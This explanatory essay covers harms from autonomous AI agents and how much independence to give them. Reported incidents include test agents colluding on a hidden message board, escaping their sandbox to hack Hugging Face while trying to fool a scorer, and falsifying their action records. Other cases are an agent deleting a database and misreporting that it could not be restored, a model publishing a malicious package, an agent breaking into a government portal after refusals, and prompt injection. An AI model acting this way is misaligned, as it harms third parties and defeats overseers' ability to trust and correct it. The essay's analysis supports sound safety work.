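Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day the review began and notified the organisations four days later. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

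### Working towards the score

Developers train and test models on tasks that a program or a judge can score, but the score rarely measures exactly what they want. A strongly goal-directed system may find unintended ways to raise the score, which developers call *reward hacking*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example from about ten years earlier, in which a game-playing agent repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. This did no harm because the agent could act only inside the game.

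In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the test they were being run on. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, where an agent has to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to obtain a flag. The test's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the weakness couldn't be used to obtain the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline. On 8 July, some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on this message board.

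About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They got in through exposed credentials and previously unknown security flaws, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, after a security alert about something else they had done. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI later quarantined the main model involved and delayed some of its largest training runs.

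According to early accounts, the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported this in July, along with a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". In August, METR's three investigators (two of its own staff and one from Redwood Research) concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring program worked.

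The agents needed the answers less than outsiders assumed. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They hoped that records of other runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how this check worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they generated, and the attack did not improve their scores.

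METR's evidence is good but has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This was so much text that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say these analysis agents were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, mostly 7 to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

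OpenAI still describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver of the incident but also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer, so its account overlaps a good deal with METR's. In both, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR's account is perhaps more worrying because, if it is right, keeping the answers secret wouldn't have removed the agents' motive.

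It also explains why some agents tampered with the records of their own actions. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in this in their reasoning, and about 7 per cent managed it in some places, for example by making one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. The examples METR found were small tests. Whenever investigators saw a stated reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a human. But a person who used the same record to check the agent's work would also be fooled.

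The models that Everitt and colleagues tested in 2025 looked lazy, while many of the OpenAI agents kept working for days on tasks they couldn't complete. Users want neither behavior, but a lazy agent is much less likely to break into another company.

### When text becomes an instruction

In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The prompt may label such text as less important than the user's request, but the model still has to apply the label correctly every time.

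Part of the cause is that agents change their plans in response to what they read, which is also part of what makes them useful. For example, a coding agent should take into account an instruction in a project's documentation to run a different test command. So it can't ignore all third-party text that looks like an instruction. It has to work out which instructions it has good reason to follow.

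In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. By sending an email with hidden instructions, an attacker could make the assistant leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. The same email could have made a chatbot without access to files give a strange answer, but it could not have caused a leak.

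The Hugging Face attack shows that something similar can happen without an attacker. One agent was considering running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and wrote in its reasoning that it should not. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. In its reasoning, the first agent treated this as authorisation, and it went ahead. The second agent had no authority to approve the action, and no person at OpenAI had approved it.

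This case doesn't fit neatly into Shavit and colleagues' categories. It was a failure, because OpenAI's agents did something harmful that OpenAI didn't want, but it worked much like a vulnerability. A definition of vulnerability that requires an attacker could miss cases where agents mislead one another by accident.

Agents generally had a strong influence on each other. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Some agents recruited others for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' chances of passing. A few refused to take part, calling the attack unethical in their reasoning, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

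An AI model that monitors the agent may follow the planted text too, as Shavit and colleagues point out, and the harm may then go unnoticed.

### More access than the task needs

An agent's access largely determines how much it can change. OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through a shared service on the company's network. The service was online so that it could download the software, and it didn't keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI had tested this arrangement beforehand, and each part made sense for its intended purpose. The agents used the service to exchange messages and then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

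So the harm an agent can do depends on everything it can reach, which may be far more than its operator meant to give it. Once online, the agents could also use other people's mistakes. On 10 July, one of them recovered 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the others. All 14 gave both read and write access. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

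An employee with the same initial access could have found the same route, but few would have had the time. A forensic analysis by Hugging Face, which The Decoder describes, counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, an average of nearly five a minute. A permission that is reasonably safe to give a person may therefore be unsafe to give an agent, which can try many more ways of misusing it.

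A model can get into a system through simple weaknesses. In Anthropic's three incidents, the models got into companies' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't find or use any complex flaws.

### Actions that nobody can take back

When an agent acts independently, no person approves each step, so people can often correct a mistake only after the agent has acted. This works well enough if someone can reverse the action, as when the agent edits a file that the scaffold has already copied.

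In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, an online coding platform. He reported that the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to make changes without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also wrote that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version, but he tried this and it worked.

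Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, so the agent still had access to delete the data. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false message about the rollback, the loss could have become permanent. A user who asks an agent how much damage it has done may therefore get a wrong answer.

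Claude Mythos 5 did something that was harder to reverse. In its exercise, a fictional company's documents included instructions for new staff to install a software package that didn't exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it tried several ways to get money for a phone number before finding an email provider that didn't require one.

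PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if this were the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. It never revisited this conclusion, even when real scanners started installing the package. The same false belief would have done little harm if the next step had been to read a file, so an agent needs much better evidence that it is right before it takes an irreversible step.

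### Going beyond the task

An agent that plans must set intermediate goals. A user who asks for working tests doesn't ask the agent to search the source files, but searching them is clearly part of the job. Long-term planning becomes dangerous when an intermediate goal requires something that no one has authorised.

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Researchers use the portal for aggregate figures.

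Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that the portal refused some of the agent's requests and the agent found a way around the refusals. It made the server carry out instructions without using an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

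The task did not call for an attack. The agent needed figures, and getting into the server became a step towards obtaining them. Even if frustrated by the portal, most human researchers would have responded to a refusal by emailing the agency or using the figures they had. The agent treated the refusal as an obstacle, much as a coding agent treats an error message. That is usually the right way to treat an error message, which may be why it is hard to train agents to respond differently to refusals.

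OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency first saw the email the next day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

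OpenAI's review found more unexpected activity on US government websites. Outlook India's *OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up At Govt Sites* describes three cases that differ a lot in seriousness. Agents reached public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, with no sign of a break-in. They also obtained public data from the Census Bureau, but used developer credentials they had found online. In the third case, an agent that appeared to come from OpenAI tried to hack a Department of Education website and failed.

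Transluce, an AI research lab, found the third case. It said the agents it examined were often trying to answer ordinary research questions, and that some started probing for weaknesses when the usual methods failed. Transluce also reported activity on other federal and state websites, though it couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

Blocking particular actions may not solve this problem. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues warned that an agent could get around a restriction by persuading a person to do what it couldn't do itself, for example by email. Something similar came up during the Hugging Face attack, when an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It raised the idea with the other agents as an ethical concern, and the email was stopped only because one of them rejected it.

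### Agents that do what an abuser wants

When someone deliberately misuses an agent, it may do exactly what its user asks. Better reliability then makes the harm worse, because it helps dishonest users as well as honest ones. An agent that can complete long jobs lets people attempt attacks that would otherwise need more skill or more accomplices.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless separately, and claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. The model therefore had a false picture of its situation, as in Anthropic's own tests, but this time the attackers had created it deliberately.

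The Hugging Face attack suggests what deliberate abuse could look like now. Nobody told the agents to attack the company, and they spent much of their time duplicating or interfering with one another's work. A person directing such agents at a chosen target could probably use them more efficiently. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Someone who runs an open-source model on their own computers also controls the scaffold, and can leave out any checks a commercial supplier would include.

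### How often harm happens in ordinary use

The most detailed accounts come from training and testing, where conditions differ from those that most customers encounter.

| Case | Task | Setting | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Building an app | Ordinary use | Those of the commercial product |
| Medicare portal | Research on medical spending | Internal training or testing | Without the usual ones |
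| Anthropic's three incidents | Breaking into a practice network | Testing | Safety training, but no misuse classifiers or live monitoring |
| Hugging Face | Exploiting weaknesses in software | Testing | Reduced |

In the two cybersecurity cases, the developers had asked the models to attack something, so attacks on the wrong target are less surprising. The Medicare case is better evidence about ordinary use because the agent had an ordinary question to answer. However, that agent was an internal system without the safeguards of a public product.

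Those safeguards appear to help a great deal. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with the public ChatGPT product's scaffold and standing instructions could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. Both companies are assessing their own products, and OpenAI's result covers only one kind of task.

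A hundredfold reduction can still leave a fair number of cases. If something happened in 3 per cent of unprotected runs, to use an invented figure, it would happen in about 300 of every million protected ones. But the rate for everyday work could be much lower, because few customers ask an agent to break into software, let alone software that it can't break into.

Anthropic's review provides one rate: 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. It counts only the break-ins that reviewers found, so the true rate in those tests could be higher. It is also a poor estimate for ordinary use, where the tasks are different and the safeguards are on. OpenAI searched far more material, which the Australian documents describe as billions of training and evaluation runs. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that most of the activity reviewed so far was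 routine research on public web pages. OpenAI's search doesn't provide a rate because there is no full count of incidents.

The Hugging Face figures show how much the circumstances matter. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of them used the message board and no more than 3.5 per cent joined the attack. Yet among the agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. An average over all runs would hide this difference and understate the risk to a user whose agent gets into the wrong situation.

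None of these reviews covers customers' everyday use, so they can't show how often a paying user's agent deletes a database or buys the wrong plane ticket. Cases like Lemkin's become public when the user notices the damage and decides to write about it. Smaller losses probably get less attention, and some victims don't know anything has happened. Australia's own systems had not detected the Medicare breach when OpenAI sent its email 83 days later. The small number of known cases is therefore fairly weak evidence that harm is rare.

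## How much independence to allow

The agents in those incidents acted without asking anyone, but the same models could have worked under much closer control. An agent can ask before every action or report only at the end, and its developer, deployer or user usually decides which. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. It defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that runs all day in the background but can use only a calculator has more autonomy and less power than one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

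### Two scales of control

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. They illustrate each level with an imaginary agent whose user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out. The request, model, tools and computer are the same at every level. The last column of the table gives a real product at each level, as of June 2025.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | Control the user keeps | Example |
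|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and does the work | The agent acts only when the user asks or agrees | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the tasks with the user | The user can edit the agent's work or take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Does most of the work, but asks which topics to explore further | The user can request changes but not take over | Gemini Deep Research |
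| L4 | Approver | Does the work, and asks only for a password or a final yes to the report's format | The user approves or rejects, and can say beforehand what needs approval | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Activity logs and an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

The labels can be confusing because they describe the user, not the agent. The user of OpenAI's Operator is a collaborator on this scale. In an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent describe, the AI acts as a consultant. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a low level doesn't guarantee that a person is in control.

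Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use a different scale, based on how much of a program's course the model decides. An invented program that handles customers' emails can illustrate it:

| Level | What the model decides | In the email program |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Summarises an email for the program to display |
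| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | Sends the email to billing or to technical support |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | Looks up the customer's account |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and when to stop | Keeps looking things up and replying until it has settled the complaint |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes and runs a program that corrects the billing records |

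The two scales can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Claude Code in manual mode writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table, but its user has to approve each command, so it is well below the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. The reverse is true of the agents that businesses build with HubSpot's Breeze to work on their internal records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* puts these agents at L5 once a change in the data can set them off without anyone's approval, but in Mitchell and colleagues' table they are probably multi-step agents at most, because they use the tools they are given. Feng and colleagues' scale is better for judging whether anyone can step in, and Mitchell and colleagues' is better for judging how hard an agent's actions are to predict. Neither covers which passwords the agent holds, so a risk assessment also needs something like Kasirzadeh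 and Gabriel's efficacy scale.

Numbered levels of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can support regulation. Those levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car needs no driver. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels directly from the driving levels, and in Feng's levels, too, the person's role shrinks as the system's grows.

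The comparison with cars is limited because a car has one job, while an agent may get a different one every few minutes. The Index rates ChatGPT Agent from L2 to L4 and notes that users of such products may not anticipate when a request will lead to real actions. The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. To be listed in the Index, an agent needs at least level 3 for autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which the Index treats as equivalent to L2 on Feng's.

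Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, tools and environment. If the developer added a new tool, such as one that can change a database, the agent would need a new certificate. To find the level, testers would first run the agent alone and then gradually give it more help until it reached a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeded alone would be L5. This procedure partly measures ability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An incompetent agent with no controls would get a lower level than a competent one, even though its user had no more control over it.

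### How much independence people allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent.

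Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves each command can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting, and an agent that runs without approvals may take longer turns, which leave more time to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). So users pay some attention to the work, but it's less clear that they would notice a dangerous command.

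The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more independence than users give them, partly because METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take people nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures human working time. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a 45-minute turn covers nearly four hours of human work. METR's figure is also for a 50 per cent success rate, so it gives little reason to leave an agent unsupervised. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to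 3.3 per session.

The agent also limits its own independence by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and asking for approval or confirmation in 11 per cent. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

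Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by other companies' agents. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 per cent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest ones (87 per cent). Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and couldn't tell whether a person reviewed the work later or whether a financial trade was real.

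The Index gives a wider view of the market, with 30 products from many developers as of the end of 2025:

| Type of product | Number | Usual level on Feng's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | L1 to L2 while a person designs them, often L3 to L5 once they are running |

Users of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, can't easily step in between making a request and the agent finishing it. Browser agents are among the agents most exposed to prompt injection, because they read web pages that anyone can write, yet they get some of the least supervision. Command-line tools for developers were stricter, and three required explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files. The researchers relied on public information and did not test the products, so some may have had controls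 that their makers never described.

Lassiter and Bent repeat a claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while the Index finds several products at L5. Both could be right, because an agent that users can't steer during a task still does a narrow job that a person set up, and someone can usually switch it off.

### Whether people read what they approve

Feng and colleagues list users approving actions without thinking as an open problem at L4, where the user mainly says yes or no. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. One reason Anthropic gave for the change, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, was that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts.

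That figure alone proves little. If 99 per cent of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99 per cent of them. A better test is to see what people do with commands that are known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a software vendor, gives the results of Anthropic's comparison:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

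The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's blocking rate stayed the same.

This is fairly strong evidence that approving every command is a poor safeguard. It is less certain that automatic review is as good as it looks, because Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, and testers may be less careful than people whose own databases are at risk. A classifier can also get a high catch rate by blocking too much, so the rate at which it stops harmless commands matters too. Willison agrees that constant approvals don't make people safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, because an attacker can keep rewording the planted text until something gets through.

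Using both reviewers would catch only slightly more dangerous commands than using the classifier alone. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss a dangerous command about 9.5 per cent of the time (0.864 × 0.11), compared with 11 per cent for the classifier alone.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of individual prompts. Hyrax infers that they read the plans carefully and click through the prompts. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but a person who reads a plan can see that the agent would access the live database, which may be hard to tell from one command in a long series.

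### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and her co-authors worked at Hugging Face, and made their case more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked the company. Their argument has five premises:

1. The more a system decides for itself, the more control people give up.
2. The models inside agents make mistakes and behave inconsistently, and each level gives these faults more room. A wrong answer becomes a wrong choice of tool, and then a series of wrong steps.
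3. Wider access and less oversight create further risks to safety, privacy and security. For example, an agent with access to a bank account for shopping could also empty it.
4. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can run, so they can block some kinds of harm in advance. An agent that writes and runs new code can do things they never foresaw, and might override human control.
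5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, and systems that keep some human control offer a better balance.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

The first premise is close to true by definition. For the second and third, the researchers collected statements about agents from companies, surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and trust. They reasoned about how each would change with autonomy but didn't measure the change, so their claim that risk rises with autonomy is an argument, though the incidents of 2026 fit it well.

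They also cite a 1980 incident in which, by their account, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and only people comparing different warning systems discovered the error. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge of irreversible decisions. But the people who caught the false alarm had a second source of information and a strong reason to check it, while someone who clicks through Claude Code's prompts often has neither.

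The fifth premise is the weakest. In their own review, Mitchell and colleagues find that agents become more helpful at each level because they need less guidance, and that accurate ones can save more time. The last step up therefore presumably has some benefit, and the question is whether it is worth the risk. Some people hope that fully autonomous artificial general intelligence would help with problems like hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that, if anyone builds such a system, people should still keep some control over it.

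### Replies to the argument

The most obvious reply is that millions of people already use agents that write and run code. Mitchell and colleagues' table classifies any agent that can do this as fully autonomous, which would include Claude Code and Codex even when the user approves every command. Their introduction, however, defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent that stays in its sandbox does not qualify. This second definition is more sensible, but it makes the conclusion less controversial, since few companies would defend an agent with no constraints.

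The argument still applies to agents whose constraints don't hold. OpenAI had set limits for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the agents got past them by exploiting flaws in a shared service and ran code far beyond what OpenAI intended. Whether an agent is fully autonomous in the second sense therefore depends partly on how good its sandbox is, and the developer may be wrong about that.

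Another reply is that human control can become a formality. A company could satisfy a rule requiring "some human control" by adding a prompt that nobody reads, and an agent with a tired approver may be only slightly safer than one with no approver. Mitchell and colleagues ask for meaningful oversight, reliable ways to override an agent and new methods to verify that it stays within its limits. The reply doesn't refute them, but it does mean that their preferred alternative is harder to achieve than it sounds.

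Supervision also reduces the benefit of handing over work. If a job involves 200 commands and each approval takes ten seconds, a person spends over half an hour on approvals and has to stay nearby for the whole job. Anthropic says that business customers who used automatic mode submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The true gain could be much smaller, because customers who chose that mode may already have been the heaviest users, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work. Feng and colleagues add that intervening can sometimes make the result worse, for instance when the information is too complex for the person to follow.

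Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to full autonomy because the principal loses control, but would accept it only if the system is contained, aligned and limited in its capabilities. Feng and colleagues similarly think that careful work on L5 agents may be justified in a closed environment. A game-playing agent on an isolated computer could probably qualify, but an agent with the passwords to a live website couldn't. In practice, this conditional approach is close to Mitchell and colleagues' second definition, but it is more useful because it specifies what developers would have to demonstrate. The Hugging Face attack suggests that developers should test containment even when the environment was designed to be closed.

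### Seven practices and their limits

Most deployers will choose something between full autonomy and constant approval, and need other ways to prevent harm. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices, intended to work together so that one can catch what another misses:

| Practice | What it can catch | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test the agent for the task | Common mistakes, before anyone relies on it | Rare situations that the testers didn't think of |
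| Limit its actions and require approval | Known high-stakes actions, such as large payments | People may approve without reading or understanding |
| Set cautious defaults | Mistakes about things the user didn't mention | Developers can't foresee every gap, and too many questions annoy users |
| Make its activity visible | Wrong goals and errors, during the work or afterwards | Records can be misleading or too long to read |
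| Monitor it automatically | Bad actions at a speed and volume that people can't match | The monitor can share the agent's weaknesses, costs money and may invade privacy |
| Make it traceable to a person | Deliberate abuse, by deterring people who don't want to be identified | Criminals can fake identities, and some victims never deal with the agent directly |
| Keep it interruptible | Harm that is still going on | Some harm is already done, and stopping halfway can cause more |

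Shavit and colleagues say that these practices are not enough even for 2023 systems, and that none of them covers how to protect agents from hijacking. That omission looks more serious now that prompt injection is a familiar problem.

*Testing* should also cover whether an agent keeps to its limits, though Shavit and colleagues leave open how best to check this. An agent that strays outside its limits weakens several of the other practices too. Permissions and approval prompts work best when a model treats a refusal as final, and if a model tends to look for ways around its limits, much more depends on the sandbox. Autonomy is therefore only partly a design choice, since a developer can specify L2 but still needs a model that will stay there. Most outsiders can't check whether a model will. The Index found no published internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents, and documented outside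 testing for only three.

Evidence from Claude Code suggests that agents should ask for approval rarely, and only for important actions. Shavit and colleagues also suggest pausing an agent after a set time until a person reviews its work and lets it continue. This would have limited how long OpenAI's agents could spend on their message board, provided the reviewer looked at the board.

A useful default is for agents to choose the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. They can also ask the user when they are unsure, as Claude Code does, but knowing more about users doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Shavit and colleagues cite systems that tell users what they seem to want to hear.

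*Visible activity* includes the model's written reasoning and a list of its actions. The reasoning is easy to read, but it sometimes doesn't reflect how the model reached its conclusion. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is worse, because it may make up a reason. The list of actions is usually more reliable, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with their own records, so the list should be kept by a system the agent can't reach. Shavit and colleagues sensibly add that actions people only review afterwards should be easier to reverse than those they approve beforehand. The Index found detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning, in 10 of the 30 products. Twelve offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

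The evidence for *automatic monitoring* is stronger than it was in 2023, since the classifier in Claude Code caught far more dangerous commands than people did. That test covered single commands, and it is harder to recognise an attack split into harmless-looking steps, such as the small tasks that the hackers gave Claude Code in 2025.

Tracing an agent to its user would require some form of identification, which Shavit and colleagues compare to registering a business. They would keep it optional in many circumstances to protect privacy, but a bank could refuse to deal with an agent that had none. Of the 30 current products in the Index, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and six sent web traffic that looked like a person using Chrome. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from.

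*Interruption* is crude but important, and it is harder than it sounds. If a user stops an agent that has invited only two of the five people to a meeting, those two may turn up without the others. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare a fallback, such as a message to the two guests that is sent if it stops. The user also needs to be able to stop any other agents the first one has started. The Index found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others could run without supervision but had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms could only stop all agents at once.

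### Who is to blame for the plane ticket

When all of these practices fail, someone has to bear the loss. Even in the simple case of the assistant that bought its user an unwanted ticket to Japan, an ordinary test of causation doesn't settle who should pay. Under that test, a party caused the loss if it wouldn't have happened had that party acted differently. The model developer, the deployer, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so all four caused the loss, and the test gives no reason to choose between them.

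Shavit and colleagues suggest looking at incentives instead. In their view, a key aim of accountability is to make harm less likely and less severe as efficiently as possible. Suppose, using invented figures, that unwanted purchases by one assistant cost its users $100,000 a year. The deployer could add a confirmation screen for $20,000 and prevent 80 per cent of the losses, or the developer could retrain the model for $200,000 and prevent 90 per cent. The screen is the better choice. But if ten such assistants use the same model, retraining it prevents $900,000 of losses, while adding ten screens costs the same $200,000 and prevents only $800,000. The best party to hold accountable can therefore depend on how widely a model is used, which the user and the airline may not know.

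The parties also know different things. The developer can't guarantee how its model will behave in every product, while the deployer can't inspect a model it gets from someone else and may not know what each customer will use the product for. The Index describes this problem for HubSpot's Breeze, where neither the platform nor the business that sets up the agent fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

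Shavit and colleagues propose agreeing in advance on basic practices for each party. For example, if deployers had agreed to confirm any purchase over $100, a deployer that skipped this step would be an obvious first party to hold responsible. The right division of responsibility would still vary. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more of it, while the developer might bear more for an app sold to the public as a personal diagnostic tool.

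Requiring approval could make the division less fair. If the assistant had asked the user to confirm the ticket, and the user had clicked "yes" out of habit after fifty harmless requests, the deployer could say the user had agreed to it. Shavit and colleagues warn that a party can end up responsible for something it couldn't reasonably have prevented. A deployer that relies on its customers' approval should therefore have to show that the approval works. It could plant an occasional unwanted purchase among the requests, cancel it before any money moved, and count how many customers noticed.

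## What happens when many people hand over their work

A careful company can test its agent, limit what the agent can access and make sure its approvals work, but it can't control how much checking its competitors do, how many other firms rely on the same model, or whether anyone else is training new staff. Shavit and colleagues call the effects of many people using agents at once *indirect impacts*, and doubt that good practice by developers, deployers and users will be enough to deal with them.

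### Adoption races

An agent can do well on average and still fail badly in rare cases. Shavit and colleagues imagine a coding agent that writes software quickly but occasionally leaves a serious security flaw. A software company thinks a competitor is using this agent without supervision to release features faster. It fears losing customers, so it does the same. Both companies' software is now open to attack, although each would have preferred to go more slowly.

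Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose two firms each make $10 million a year if both review their agents' code. A firm that skips the review takes $4 million of profit from a competitor that doesn't. But it has a 3 per cent chance each year of a breach that costs it $100 million, an expected loss of $3 million. The table gives the expected profits in millions of dollars.

| | Firm B reviews | Firm B skips the review |
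|---|---|---|
| Firm A reviews | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 6, B: 11 |
| Firm A skips the review | A: 11, B: 6 | A: 7, B: 7 |

Firm A makes $1 million more by skipping the review, whatever firm B does, and the same is true of firm B. So both skip it and make $7 million each, instead of the $10 million each would make if both did the review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

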